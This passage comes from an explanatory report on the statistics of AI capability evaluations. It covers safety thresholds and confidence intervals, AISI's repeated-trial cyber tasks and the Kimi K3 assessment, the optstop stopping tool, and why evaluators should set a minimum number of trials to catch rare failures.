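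Suppose a company set such a threshold at a doubling of speed. An estimate of 1.9 would fall just short, but the interval would extend well above and well below the threshold. The company would need to decide in advance whether the best estimate or the upper bound counts. For a safety threshold, the upper bound is the more cautious choice, and it gives the company reason to collect better data. Outsiders have little chance of checking such a decision at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

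### Official evaluators and the number of trials

Government evaluators also average results across attempts. AISI, for example, gives each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks and reports the mean success rate. It used this measure to estimate how far openly available models lag behind closed ones, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. Averaging suits this estimate because the estimate compares models on the same tasks.

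If a model's true success rates across tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for luck in trials and tasks would give a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points for its performance on new tasks of the same kind. Unlimited attempts at the same 70 tasks would reduce that error only to 3.5 points.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights later that month. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model. For such a release, an estimate of what the model can do with many attempts and a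 large budget is more informative than how far it lags behind other models.

AISI has also released optstop, a tool that decides how many trials to run. According to AISI, it keeps running trials where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping when an estimate is precise avoids some of the bias that comes from stopping at a striking result, and it saves trials on tasks that a model always passes or always fails.

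Tools that decide when to stop running trials can stop too early to detect rare failures. After 20 trials without a failure, the results don't vary, so a rule that measures precision by their variation would stop, even though the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. An evaluator looking for a serious failure should therefore first set a minimum number of trials, based on the highest failure rate that would be acceptable in use.
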